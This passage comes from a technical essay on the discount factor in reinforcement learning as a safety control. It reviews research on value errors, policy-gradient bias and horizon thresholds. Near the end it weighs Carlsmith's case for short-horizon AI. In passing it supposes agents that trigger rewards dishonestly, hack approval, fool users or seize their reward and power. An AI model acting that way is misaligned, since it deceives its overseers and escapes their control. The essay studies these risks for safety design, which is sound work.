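This result lets us repair the bound on sacrifice. The original derivation assumed an optimal agent. If the agent may fall short of the best return by 2γε/(1−γ), that amount is simply added to the limit:

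sacrifice over the first H steps ≤ γ^H·R/(1−γ) + 2γε/(1−γ)

With γ = 0.9, H = 100, R = 1 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.00027 + 0.18. Delaying the payoff shrinks the first term but not the second. To make the second term as small as the first, the designer would need value estimates accurate to within about 0.000015.

Lowering γ reduces both terms. Singh and Yee also give a version based on one-step errors, because measuring ε requires knowing the optimal values. If no one-step error exceeds b, then ε is at most b/(1−γ), and the loss is at most 2γb/(1−γ)². With b = 0.01, this bound on the loss is 1.8 at γ = 0.9 and 198 at γ = 0.99. The second figure is larger than the agent's maximum possible return.

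A small loss of discounted return can still mean a large change in behaviour. Singh and Yee warn that if γ is low enough, a policy that reaches a distant goal and one that never reaches it may have almost the same value, so small numerical errors can determine which one the agent follows. Such errors may also lead a short-sighted agent to pursue or avoid a harm 100 steps away, even if its designer expects it to ignore anything that distant.

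### Why estimates tend to be too high

Even errors that average zero push the estimates up. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, trace this to the step in which Q-learning takes the highest of several estimates, since the highest is often one with a lucky error. Suppose n actions are equally good and their errors are independent and uniform between −ε and ε. On average the n errors divide that range into n+1 equal gaps of 2ε/(n+1), so the largest error averages

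ε − 2ε/(n+1) = ε(n−1)/(n+1)

With five actions and errors of up to 0.1, the overshoot is 0.067. The update multiplies it by γ, which reduces it to 0.06 at γ = 0.9. If this happens at every update, the overshoot acts as the constant bias b, and the estimates end up 0.6 too high.

Thrun and Schwartz use this to work out which discount factors can succeed when the only reward is a 1 for reaching the goal. The final move is worth 1, and the move before it is worth γ. If overestimation raises the earlier move's value above 1, the agent will stay one step from the goal instead of reaching it. With five actions and errors of up to 0.3, this can happen when γ is above 0.83. A low γ also causes problems on longer paths, because it makes neighbouring states far from the goal almost equal in value. With errors of up to 0.1, a six-step path needs a γ between about 0.67 and 0.90, and no γ works for an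 eight-step path. These figures assume the worst case, in which the errors fall where they do the most damage.

They also trained a simulated robot to find a goal around an obstacle. Learning failed completely at γ = 0.98 with their most successful method for storing estimates. One of the less successful methods often overestimated values by 10 or more, although no reward was larger than 1.

This overestimation might matter for safety because estimates are usually least accurate for actions the agent has rarely tried. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate may then favor unfamiliar plans, and a low γ wouldn't prevent this if the error is in the first step of the plan.

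### Estimates outside the possible range

In some cases the estimates don't settle at all. van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, illustrate this with two states whose estimated values are w and 2w. All rewards are zero, so the correct w is zero. The first state leads to the second, and the algorithm updates only the first. Its target is γ·2w, so each update changes w in proportion to

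2γw − w = (2γ−1)w

If γ is above 1/2, each update moves w further from zero. With γ = 0.9 and a step size of 0.1, w grows by 8% per update and is about 2,200 times its starting size after 100 updates. If γ is below 1/2, w shrinks toward zero, the correct value.

This example combines the three ingredients of the "deadly triad": bootstrapping, using one parameter for several states, and learning off-policy, meaning from experience that doesn't match what the policy being evaluated would encounter. *Reinforcement Learning* describes the danger as a self-reinforcing loop in which the algorithm computes its targets from its own estimates, and both can grow without limit. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* contrasts a six-state example of this growth, published by Baird in 1995, with TD-Gammon, a successful backgammon program that also used bootstrapping and shared parameters but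 learned from games played with its current policy.

Deep Q-learning has all three ingredients, yet by 2015 it had learned to play many Atari games. To see how often its estimates went wrong, van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of it on 57 games. They ran each of 336 combinations of settings three times per game. Rewards were limited to between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so every true value had to lie between −100 and 100. They recorded whether each run ever produced an estimate outside that range.

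The variants differed in how they computed the target. A target network is a copy of the main network that the algorithm refreshes only occasionally, so the targets don't shift with every update. Double Q-learning uses one network to choose the next action and the other to value it, so a chance overestimate in one is less likely to affect the target.

| Method | Network that chooses the next action | Network that values it | Runs with impossible estimates |
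|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | main | main | 61% |
| Inverse double Q-learning | target | main | 33% |
| Double Q-learning | main | target | about 10% |

Using the target network for both jobs was also among the most stable choices. Reducing bootstrapping made Q-learning much more stable. Its value estimates left the possible range in 94% of runs when it used the next state's estimate after a single reward, compared with 21% when it first added up ten actual rewards. Larger networks made plain Q-learning somewhat less stable, although they played better.

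No run's estimates grew without limit, but they often rose above a million and then fell back below 100. Agents with impossible estimates usually played poorly, but some with estimates of around 1,000 played fairly well because they still ranked the actions roughly correctly. An agent's choices depend only on that ranking, so a designer can't infer how well it behaves from whether its estimates are plausible.

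These were short runs of 2018 algorithms, and later work has reduced the problem but not removed it. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) finds that overestimation persists in the usual form of double Q-learning because the target network is a delayed copy of the main network, so their errors are related. Training two value functions that learn from each other reduced overestimation and improved overall results on the same 57 games. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the instability never disappeared, but target networks and the reuse of stored experience made learning stable enough in practice.

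More recent experiments have focused on errors that build up over long tasks. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested two algorithms, without discounting, on a "combination lock", a chain of up to 4,096 states in which one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. One algorithm bootstrapped after every step and the other after 64 steps. Their one-step errors were similar, but the first algorithm had much larger errors in its values, and these grew with distance from the end of the chain. A bigger network or a lower learning rate hardly helped.

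Adding up more actual rewards before bootstrapping can also distort value estimates, because the stored experience may contain bad actions, whose results then lower the estimates for the states before them. When Xu and colleagues put occasional wrong moves into the combination-lock data, the 64-step method failed. Their algorithm extends a target through a stored action only if the action's estimated value is at least as high as that of several alternatives. It had the lowest errors at every chain length, but it relies on the same estimates it is meant to correct.

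### Clipping the estimates

When rewards have known limits, so do values, and a designer can simply forbid estimates outside the possible range. Hoppe and Toussaint (2020), in *QGRAPH-Bounded Q-Learning*, give the range for rewards between r_min and r_max as

min(r_min, r_min/(1−γ)) to max(r_max, r_max/(1−γ))

The minimum and maximum allow for episodes that end after one more reward. For rewards between 0 and 1, the range is 0 to 10 at γ = 0.9. Clipping the targets to this range during training stops them from growing to a million.

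Clipping value estimates doesn't make them accurate. At γ = 0.9, a clipped estimate of the next state's value can still be wrong by 10, which changes the apparent value of an action by 9. That is about 34,000 times the total discounted weight of all rewards from step 100 onward. Clipping estimates after they have been learned can also make the agent's choices worse. If two actions have estimates of 900 and 1,000, in the right order, clipping both to 100 leaves the agent unable to tell which is better.

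At a very low γ, though, clipping gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on accurate estimates. If an agent knows its immediate rewards, which lie between 0 and R, and adds γ times a clipped estimate of the next state's value, it will never give up more than γR/(1−γ) of immediate reward. This is the same limit that the original bound gives for a payoff one step away. With R = 1, the limit is 0.11 at γ = 0.1, but once γ reaches 0.5 it is at least 1, which is the most immediate reward the agent could give up anyway. Ordinary Q-learning lacks this guarantee because it learns a single number for immediate and future reward together and can get either part wrong. At γ = 0, the agent can't inherit errors from an estimate of the next state, but it can still misjudge its immediate reward, as Krueger and colleagues' Q-learning test showed.

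Hoppe and Toussaint also examined which kinds of experience make estimates unreliable. They trained a small network on every possible selection from four stored moves between three states, with ten random starting points each, and checked how much the estimates varied. Estimates were almost perfect for moves that ended the episode, and nearly as good for moves from which the agent could still reach an ending. They varied much more when the stored data broke off mid-task, and most of all when the data looped without ever reaching an ending.

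An agent that runs indefinitely may have many such gaps and loops in its data. To address this, Hoppe and Toussaint compute exact values for part of the stored experience and use them as lower limits on the estimates during training. These limits correct estimates that are too low, but not those that are too high.

### The missing discount in policy-gradient methods

Policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE, which adjust the policy directly, have a different problem with γ. To raise the discounted return from the start of an episode, the update for the action at step t should be

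Δθ = α · γ^t · G_t · ∇ ln π(a_t | s_t)

The factor γ^t appears because anything from step t onward is worth only γ^t as much at the start. Most implementations leave it out, as the REINFORCE formula earlier did, for a practical reason. At γ = 0.9, the factor would shrink an update at step 50 to half a per cent of its size, so the agent would hardly learn how to act late in an episode.

In *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, Nota and Thomas (2020) reviewed the eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library. All eight omitted the factor, and only one of the papers that introduced them pointed this out. They also proved that without the factor, the average update need not be the gradient of any objective, discounted or not, so there may be no quantity that training maximizes.

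Their proof uses two decisions. The agent first chooses with probability p₁ to move to a second state, where it chooses with probability p₂ to collect a reward of 1. Separate parameters θ₁ and θ₂ control the two probabilities through the usual S-shaped curve, whose slope is p(1−p). Without the factor γ^t, the average updates are

for θ₁: γ · p₁(1−p₁) · p₂

for θ₂: p₁ · p₂(1−p₂)

If both updates were slopes of one objective, the first would change with θ₂ at the same rate as the second changes with θ₁. The rates are γp₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂) and p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂), which are equal only if γ = 1. Multiplying the second update by the missing factor γ makes the rates equal.

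In this example the updates still push both probabilities the right way. Nota and Thomas give another example in which the updates lead to the worst possible policy. An agent trained at γ = 0 makes two decisions, and a single parameter gives it the same action probabilities at both. The first action earns 1 at the first decision and −2 at the second, followed by a final reward of 100. The second action earns −1 and then 2, followed by −100. Always choosing the first action gives a total of 99, and always choosing the second gives −99.

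At γ = 0, the update at the first decision favours the first action by 2, the difference between 1 and −1. The update at the second decision favours the second action by 4. Training adds the two updates, so it always moves towards the second action, and the agent ends up with the lowest immediate reward at the start and the lowest total reward. With the factor γ^t, only the first decision would count at γ = 0, and the agent would learn to choose the first action. Nota and Thomas say that similar examples exist at γ = 0.99 and above if the task is long enough.

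This agent exceeds the bound on sacrifice. It was trained at γ = 0, but it gives up 2 units of reward at the first decision, and no later payoff explains the loss.

The mismatch is harmless if the agent can adjust its behaviour in each state separately, because a policy that maximises the discounted return from every state also maximises it from the first. It becomes harmful when states share parameters, as they do in every neural network. *Revisiting Estimation Bias in Policy Gradients for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Ye and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the agent has to choose one action in the first state and the other in the second but can't tell the states apart. Its best policy is to choose at random with equal odds. Training without the factor makes the odds γ to 1, which yields a fraction 4γ/(1+γ)² of the best return. That is 99.7% at γ = 0.9, 89% at γ = 0.5 and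 33% at γ = 0.1.

Nota and Thomas's analysis explains why the mismatch gets worse as γ falls. The usual update adds up the directions that would improve the discounted return from each state the agent visits, with weight 1 on the starting state and 1−γ on every later visit. It ignores the policy's effect on which states the agent visits. A later visit has a weight of 0.01 at γ = 0.99 and 0.9 at γ = 0.1. *Analysis of On-policy Policy Gradient Methods under the Distribution Mismatch* (2025) likewise proves that the difference between the two ways of weighting states vanishes as γ approaches 1. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the usual update as an approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted return, with an error at most proportional to 1−γ. Researchers who use γ = 0.99 can therefore mostly ignore the mismatch, but a designer who chooses γ = 0.1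 for safety has to account for it.

Restoring the discount factor would be a poor fix for that designer, because at γ = 0.1 the agent would learn almost nothing after the first two or three steps of an episode. It would be better to test directly whether the trained agent gives up near-term reward.

In a revision of October 2026, Nota and Thomas limit their result to the plain update, averaged over episodes that the current policy generates. They leave open what happens in algorithms such as PPO, which improve a temporary objective on a fixed batch of data, and in those that learn from stored experience. They also say that methods without the factor work well in practice and that nobody fully knows why. Pan and colleagues offer a partial explanation. In simulated control tasks, the plain update did much worse without the factor than with it, but the gap largely closed with a small learning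 rate, with optimisers that scale the step for each parameter, or with a penalty for changing the policy too much at once. Most modern training uses at least one of these.

### A separate setting for assigning credit

Many policy-gradient algorithms also learn value estimates, which they use in training to judge how much better an action turned out than expected. This difference is the action's advantage. A common way to estimate it has a second setting, λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, which people sometimes confuse with the discount factor. The method starts from the surprise at each step, the amount by which the reward and the next estimate together exceed the present estimate:

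δ_t = r_t + γV̂(s_{t+1}) − V̂(s_t)

It then adds up the surprises that follow the action, with weights that shrink by a factor of γλ per step:

advantage = δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

At λ = 0, the sum includes only the first surprise, so the algorithm relies on the next state's estimate. At λ = 1, the intermediate estimates cancel, leaving the actual discounted return minus V̂(s_t).

With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, γλ is about 0.94, and the weights on later surprises fall below 1% after 76 steps, instead of 459 at λ = 1. An unexpected reward of 1 that arrives 100 steps after an action at first adds only 0.002 to the action's advantage, compared with 0.37 at λ = 1. But training on that reward also raises the value estimates of the states just before it, then of the states before those, and reaching any of them then produces a positive surprise. Once the estimates are accurate, the later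 surprises average zero and the action gets the same credit on average at every λ.

λ therefore controls how credit reaches an action, while γ controls how much a delayed reward is worth in the end. A designer who set γ to 0.999 and λ to 0.9 might point out that surprises lose 99% of their weight within 44 steps. With good value estimates, training would still favour policies that plan over the 4,603 steps that γ allows.

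When value estimates are poor, λ also determines how much they distort the advantage. If V̂(s_{t+1}) alone is too high by 1, the advantage is too high by γ(1−λ), because the next temporal-difference error is too low and offsets part of the mistake. At γ = 0.99, the advantage is too high by 0.99 with λ = 0 but only 0.05 with λ = 0.95. If the estimates for all states after s_t are too high by 1, later errors offset much less of this, and the advantage is too high by γ(1−λ)/(1−γλ), or 0.83 with λ = 0.95. Thrun and Schwartz recommended a λ above 0 for this reason, since actual rewards can't be overestimated. However, a higher λ makes training noisier and lets distant rewards influence an action directly, so a designer who raises λ to rely less on the estimates depends more on γ to keep the agent short-sighted.

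## What a short horizon costs in ability

The bound on sacrifice depends only on when rewards arrive and how large they can be, so it restricts useful projects as much as harmful ones. Suppose an agent has γ = 0.99 and its only reward is 1, for finishing a 1,000-step task. At the start, that reward is worth 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. If the agent could abandon the task for an immediate reward of 0.0001, it would. With γ = 0.9, the same reward is worth less than 10^−45 at the start.

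A reward 1,000 steps away keeps half its value if γ is about 0.9993, but so does the payoff of a harmful plan with the same delay. A designer might instead leave γ at 0.99 and multiply the final reward by 23,000 to cancel the discounting. But if the agent found a way to trigger that reward dishonestly after 50 steps, its discounted value at the start would be almost 14,000 times the original reward.

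More frequent rewards are a better remedy, but somebody has to provide them. At γ = 0.9, a reward keeps about a third of its weight over ten steps, so a 1,000-step task needs 100 judgements of whether the work is going well. At γ = 0.99, ten judgements work about as well. An overseer's approval can serve as the reward, as it does in MONA. Unless more frequent rewards are added, lowering γ is not feasible for long tasks with rare rewards, such as reaching a distant goal, according to *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026).

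Designers therefore tend to fit γ to the task. The learning method in *XQCfD* (2026) uses γ = 1 − 5/T for episodes of T steps, kept between 0.95 and 0.995. An episode of 500 steps gets a γ of 0.99, which leaves a reward at the end with about 0.7% of its weight. Such a rule gives the agent a longer horizon as its tasks get longer, until γ reaches its upper limit.

### A threshold that depends on the environment

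Lowering γ doesn't always make an agent less capable. If near and distant rewards favour the same actions, a short-sighted agent and a patient one behave alike. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every environment with finitely many states and actions has a policy that is optimal at every discount factor close enough to 1. Such a policy is called Blackwell-optimal. In *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) define the Blackwell discount factor as the threshold above which every optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal, so changing γ above that threshold doesn't change which policies are optimal.

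The threshold exists because the value of a fixed policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values is also such a ratio, so it is either zero everywhere or zero at only finitely many values of γ. With finitely many policies, the ranking can therefore change at only finitely many values of γ, and above the highest of these it stays the same.

The discount factor γ at which an agent becomes willing to wait for a larger reward depends on the environment. If the agent can have a reward of 1 now or 2 after n steps, it waits when γ^n is greater than 1/2. The threshold for γ is 0.933 for a wait of ten steps and 0.9993 for a wait of 1,000.

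The threshold can be much closer to 1 when outcomes are random. In *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) construct environments in which an agent can rest with no penalty or take a penalty to attempt a climb. Suppose the penalty is 3 per attempt, each stage of the climb succeeds with probability 10%, and any failure sends the agent back to the bottom. At the top, it receives a reward of 1 per step forever. With three stages, the attempt is worthwhile only if γ is above about 0.99967, and with four stages only above about 0.999967. Each extra stage moves the threshold ten times closer to 1. Allamigeon and colleagues also cite environments with n states in which the threshold value of 1/(1−γ) is on the order of 2^(n/3), so it roughly doubles with every three states added.

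General guarantees about the threshold are weak. Grand-Clément and Petrik derive an upper limit on it from the number of states and the precision of the rewards and probabilities. For an environment with two states, probabilities in multiples of one half, and rewards between −1 and 1 in steps of one half, their formula guarantees only that the threshold is below 1 minus about 10^−12. The true threshold will usually be far lower, and Allamigeon and colleagues improve on the formula, but the size of a problem is still not enough to determine a suitable γ. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) points out that a few states may be responsible for a very high threshold. An agent with a low γ could therefore act as well as one with a high γ almost everywhere and still fail at the few decisions that matter in the long run.

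Setting γ above the threshold does not restrain an optimal agent. The agent follows a policy that would also be optimal for an almost perfectly patient agent, even if that policy includes harmful long-term plans. Discounting can change what the agent does only when γ is below the threshold, and each such change makes the policy worse by a patient agent's standards.

The agent's behaviour also doesn't shift steadily from short-sighted to patient as γ rises. In one of Grand-Clément and Petrik's examples, one action gives a reward of 1 at once, while another gives 6 on the next step and −8 on the step after. The immediate reward is better when γ is below 1/4 or above 1/2, and the delayed one is better in between. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example with the same pattern, using a fork in a path. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that, for any even number of chosen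 values of γ, there is a problem in which the better of two policies changes at each of those values. An agent that behaves well at γ = 0.9 and at γ = 0.99 may therefore behave badly at 0.95.

### Why a shorter horizon can earn more

The discussion so far assumes that the agent knows its environment. When it has to learn about the environment from limited data, planning with a lower γ can earn more reward, even when that reward is evaluated with a higher γ.

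Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, separate the γ an agent plans with from the γ used to score it. Their agent estimates from experience how likely each action is to lead to each state, then plans as though the estimates were exact. A long horizon gives it more opportunity to exploit errors in the estimates, so its plan may do badly in the real environment.

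To make this precise, they fix the rewards and count the policies that could be optimal under some set of transition probabilities. At γ = 0 this set contains only the policy that takes the highest immediate reward in every state (if there are no ties). The set never shrinks as γ rises, and a smaller set leaves less room to fit noise. For γ close enough to 1, it contains at least A^(S−2) policies, where A is the number of actions and S the number of states. With two actions and ten states, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

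The result from Jiang and colleagues is compatible with Turner's finding that a low γ excludes no behaviour by itself, because Turner fixes the environment and varies the rewards, while Jiang and colleagues fix the rewards and vary the environment. Once the rewards are fixed, a low γ does narrow what an optimal agent might do, towards taking the largest immediate reward. That is safe only if the designer has made sure that no harmful action brings a large immediate reward.

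Jiang and colleagues then bound how much the agent loses by planning with γ when the score uses a higher value, γ_eval. If the agent has seen n outcomes of every action in every state and no reward exceeds R, then with probability at least 1 − δ the loss is at most

R(γ_eval − γ)/((1−γ_eval)(1−γ)) + [2R/(1−γ)²] · √(ln(2SAP/δ)/(2n))

Here P is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ. The first term is the loss from short-sightedness, and the second is the loss from inaccurate estimates. If γ_eval is 0.99, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 raises the first term from 0 to 90R but makes the second at least 100 times smaller. The second term also shrinks as n grows, so the best γ rises.

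In experiments on 1,000 randomly generated environments with ten states each, an agent learned from between 5 and 50 short runs and was scored at γ = 0.99. Its loss was lowest when it planned with an intermediate γ, which on average rose with the amount of data but stayed well below 0.99. In a larger task, a search program that simulated possible futures also did best at an intermediate depth, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations.

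Discounting can help agents that learn value estimates too. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, show that a lower γ is equivalent to a higher one plus a penalty on large value estimates. For γ = 0.9 and 0.99, the correction that drives learning can be rewritten as

r + 0.9V̂(s′) − V̂(s) = (1/1.1) · [1.1r + 0.99V̂(s′) − V̂(s) − 0.1V̂(s)]

The terms inside the brackets, except the last, make up the correction for an agent with γ = 0.99 and slightly larger rewards. The last term pulls every estimate towards zero. Statisticians call this regularisation and use it to stop a model from fitting noise.

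In small grid worlds, Amit and colleagues found that lowering the discount factor, γ, helped most when data were scarce, when the data covered all states about evenly, and when the agent moved slowly from one part of the environment to another. In simulated robot tasks, a γ of around 0.99 did best with 200,000 steps of experience, and lower values generally did better with fewer steps.

For agents that plan with an estimated model, there is another equivalence. Suppose the agent plans at γ, but believes that on a fraction ε of steps it will land in a random state whatever it does. If V̄ is the average value of all states, an action is worth

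r + γ[(1−ε) · E V(s′) + εV̄] = (r + γεV̄) + γ(1−ε) · E V(s′)

where E V(s′) is the expected value of the next state under the original estimates. The term γεV̄ is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect the best policy. What remains is ordinary planning with the lower discount factor γ(1−ε). *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives this derivation, and Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Discount Regularization*, develop the idea. An agent with γ = 0.9 thus makes the same choices as one with γ = 0.99 that expects to land somewhere random on one step in eleven. It doesn't plan far ahead because, in effect, it doubts that its actions will still matter.

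*Rethinking Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2024) finds that a lower γ interferes most with the estimates that have the most data behind them, although doubt would be more useful where data is scarce. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 is like adding 100 imaginary outcomes, spread evenly over all states, to an action with 1,000 recorded outcomes, but only one to an action with ten. When the agent learns values without a model, it plans as though all actions were closer in value than the data imply. Rathnam and colleagues get better results by adjusting how much doubt they add for each action in each state.

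Recent work mostly confirms the trade-off. *AdaGamma* (2026) notes that a high γ needs reliable estimates of distant rewards, which are hard to get from noisy or sparse data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) trains a controller that adjusts another program's settings while that program runs. With some reward functions, a higher γ improved the controller on larger problems but made learning less stable. The most effective combination overall used the default γ of 0.99.

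The lower γ made the agents better at collecting reward over the long run, so these gains aren't evidence of safety. Jiang and colleagues scored their agents at γ = 0.99, and Amit and colleagues scored their robots on total undiscounted reward. If a harmful plan earned the most in the long run, an agent that estimated values more accurately might be more likely to find it. The gains also don't depend on making the agent short-sighted. In some of the robot tasks, an ordinary penalty on the network's parameters, with γ left at 0.999, brought larger gains than a lower γ, though in others it brought smaller ones.

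The advantage also fades as data accumulate. Amit and colleagues mention that some large projects begin training with a low γ and raise it as the agent learns. Other designers restore the long horizon by repeating actions. *Spectral Alignment in Forward-Backward Representations via Temporal Abstraction* (2026) gets its best results by combining a moderate γ with several repeats of each action. With γ = 0.95 and five repeats, the discount per original step is 0.95^(1/5), or about 0.99, so judging this agent's horizon by γ alone would underestimate it by a factor of about five.

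### An agent that stops checking too soon

A low γ can do damage well within the effective horizon. In a sweep from July 2026, Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, compare two agents that can pay for tests before they commit to an answer. One plans only for reward. The other also values each test for the information it should provide. In the diagnosis task, the agent has to identify which of four conditions is present, using tests that are right 80% of the time. Each test costs 1, a correct answer earns 10 and a wrong one costs 50. In the selection task, the agent looks for the best of four options and can inspect them one at a time. Each figure below comes from 500 episodes:

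| γ | Diagnosis, information-seeking agent | Diagnosis, reward-only agent | Selection, information-seeking agent | Selection, reward-only agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 86.4% | 88.0% | 59.2% | 64.0% |
| 0.95 | 89.2% | 88.2% | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| 0.99 | 97.2% | 90.2% | 85.6% | 63.6% |
| 1 | 97.4% | 89.6% | 86.2% | 70.0% |

At γ = 0.9, the information-seeking agent has no advantage, and its small deficits could be chance. At γ = 0.99, it leads by 7 percentage points in diagnosis and 22 in selection. Performance is robust across these values only in a third task, which has a single kind of test and in which both agents succeed at least 99% of the time. The main text describes performance as robust without limiting the claim to that task.

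The agent does better at γ = 0.99 than at 0.9 because it gathers more evidence, running about ten tests per diagnosis instead of six and about five inspections instead of two. The episodes are short compared with the effective horizon at γ = 0.9, which is 44 steps at ε = 1%. But at that γ, a correct answer after nine tests has only 39% of its original value, which is enough to make further tests seem not worth the delay.

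The reward-only agent loses much less at low γ, so the result doesn't show that a low γ hurts every planner this way. In the diagnosis task at γ = 0.99, the extra tests reduced the information-seeking agent's reward by nearly as much as its better answers raised it, and the two agents ended up with almost the same reward. Still, 13.6% of the information-seeking agent's diagnoses were wrong at γ = 0.9, compared with 2.8% at 0.99. Lowering γ for safety may therefore make an agent less careful.

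### What developers of language-model agents use

Developers of language models have mostly avoided this loss of ability by not discounting. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) finds that nearly all frameworks for training language models with reinforcement learning set γ to 1, and that researchers rarely try other values. The return stays finite without discounting because every episode ends.

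When the only reward comes at the end, a γ below 1 favours shorter outputs, as in Ayoub and colleagues' experiments. The survey regards this as a promising and largely unexplored way to control length. On long tasks, however, discounting can shrink the final reward to almost nothing. If an agent writes 100,000 tokens to finish a job and each token counts as a step, even γ = 0.9999 gives the final reward a weight of only 0.00005 at the start. The reward shrinks much less if each tool call counts as one step, since at γ = 0.99 a job that takes 50 calls keeps 61% of its value.

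With γ = 1, rewards within an episode don't lose weight with delay, and the bound on sacrifice places no useful limit on the agent. Lowering λ, which governs how credit reaches an action, doesn't replace the missing discount. Episode length is then the only horizon that training imposes. Developers who give their agents longer jobs, with one reward at the end, lengthen that horizon without changing γ. To use a low γ as a safeguard, they would have to give up γ = 1, which suits such jobs very well.

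### Could short tasks be enough?

The loss of ability might be acceptable if short-horizon systems could do most of the work that matters. Carlsmith thinks they could do much of the research needed to make AI safe. A model can draft a paper under supervision, run a brief experiment, look for bugs in a codebase or try to break into a test system, and none of these tasks seems to require especially long-term goals. People can think about the long-term effects of the model's proposals themselves.

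He goes further and argues that such a system could help its users with a long project they couldn't manage alone. Suppose a user wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. The AI maximises only the reward it gets for the next steps it suggests, and it isn't powerful enough to seize control of that reward. If the user can recognise good next steps but not invent them, the AI's best way to earn reward is to suggest steps that really lead towards the billion dollars.

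The user in this story has the same role as the overseer in MONA, and the foresight comes from the user's judgement. An agent with a low γ and an automated reward for the final billion would achieve nothing, because the reward would be discounted to almost nothing on the first day. So the argument supports short horizons only where somebody can judge the intermediate steps. Heath's learned approval prevented hacking but left the agent failing at its task most of the time, which suggests that automating that judgement may be difficult.

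Carlsmith accepts several objections. Some tasks may be so hard that people can't even check the steps. Developers may not be able to control an AI's goals well enough to make it care only about the short term, and others could easily turn a powerful short-term system into a dangerous long-term one. He also points out that an AI that fools its user will probably produce a plan that looks good but fails, which is less alarming than a plan designed to take power. That seems right for an AI that wants only the next reward, though a bad plan for a power grid could still do a lot of harm.

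Carlsmith's remaining worry is competition. Companies want AI that raises profits over a year, and he thinks people may well train AIs with long-term goals even if safety research doesn't need them. A business that uses a short-horizon agent has to pay for all the intermediate judgements, while a competitor with a long-horizon agent may need only one at the end. Even a modest advantage in cost or quality could lead most customers to choose the competitor.

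Developers want models to care about the long term partly for safety reasons. In Carlsmith's example, a developer that trains a model to be harmless wants it to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for a decade. The developer hopes to instil this long-term concern even though the training conversations may be short.

Long-horizon training has drawbacks that may slow the shift. Each example takes longer to complete, and a single reward at the end gives little information about which of many actions deserved it. Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that an agent with little experience of long tasks may do better if it plans over shorter ones, so for a while the commercially sensible horizon might be too short for a takeover. But the same results imply that the best horizon lengthens as experience accumulates, and companies that deploy agents on long jobs collect that experience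 every day. If developers always build for the longest horizon that is currently profitable, the horizons they consider short will lengthen each year. To resist this, they would have to try to solve long tasks with agents trained over much shorter horizons, even when training over longer ones would be easier.
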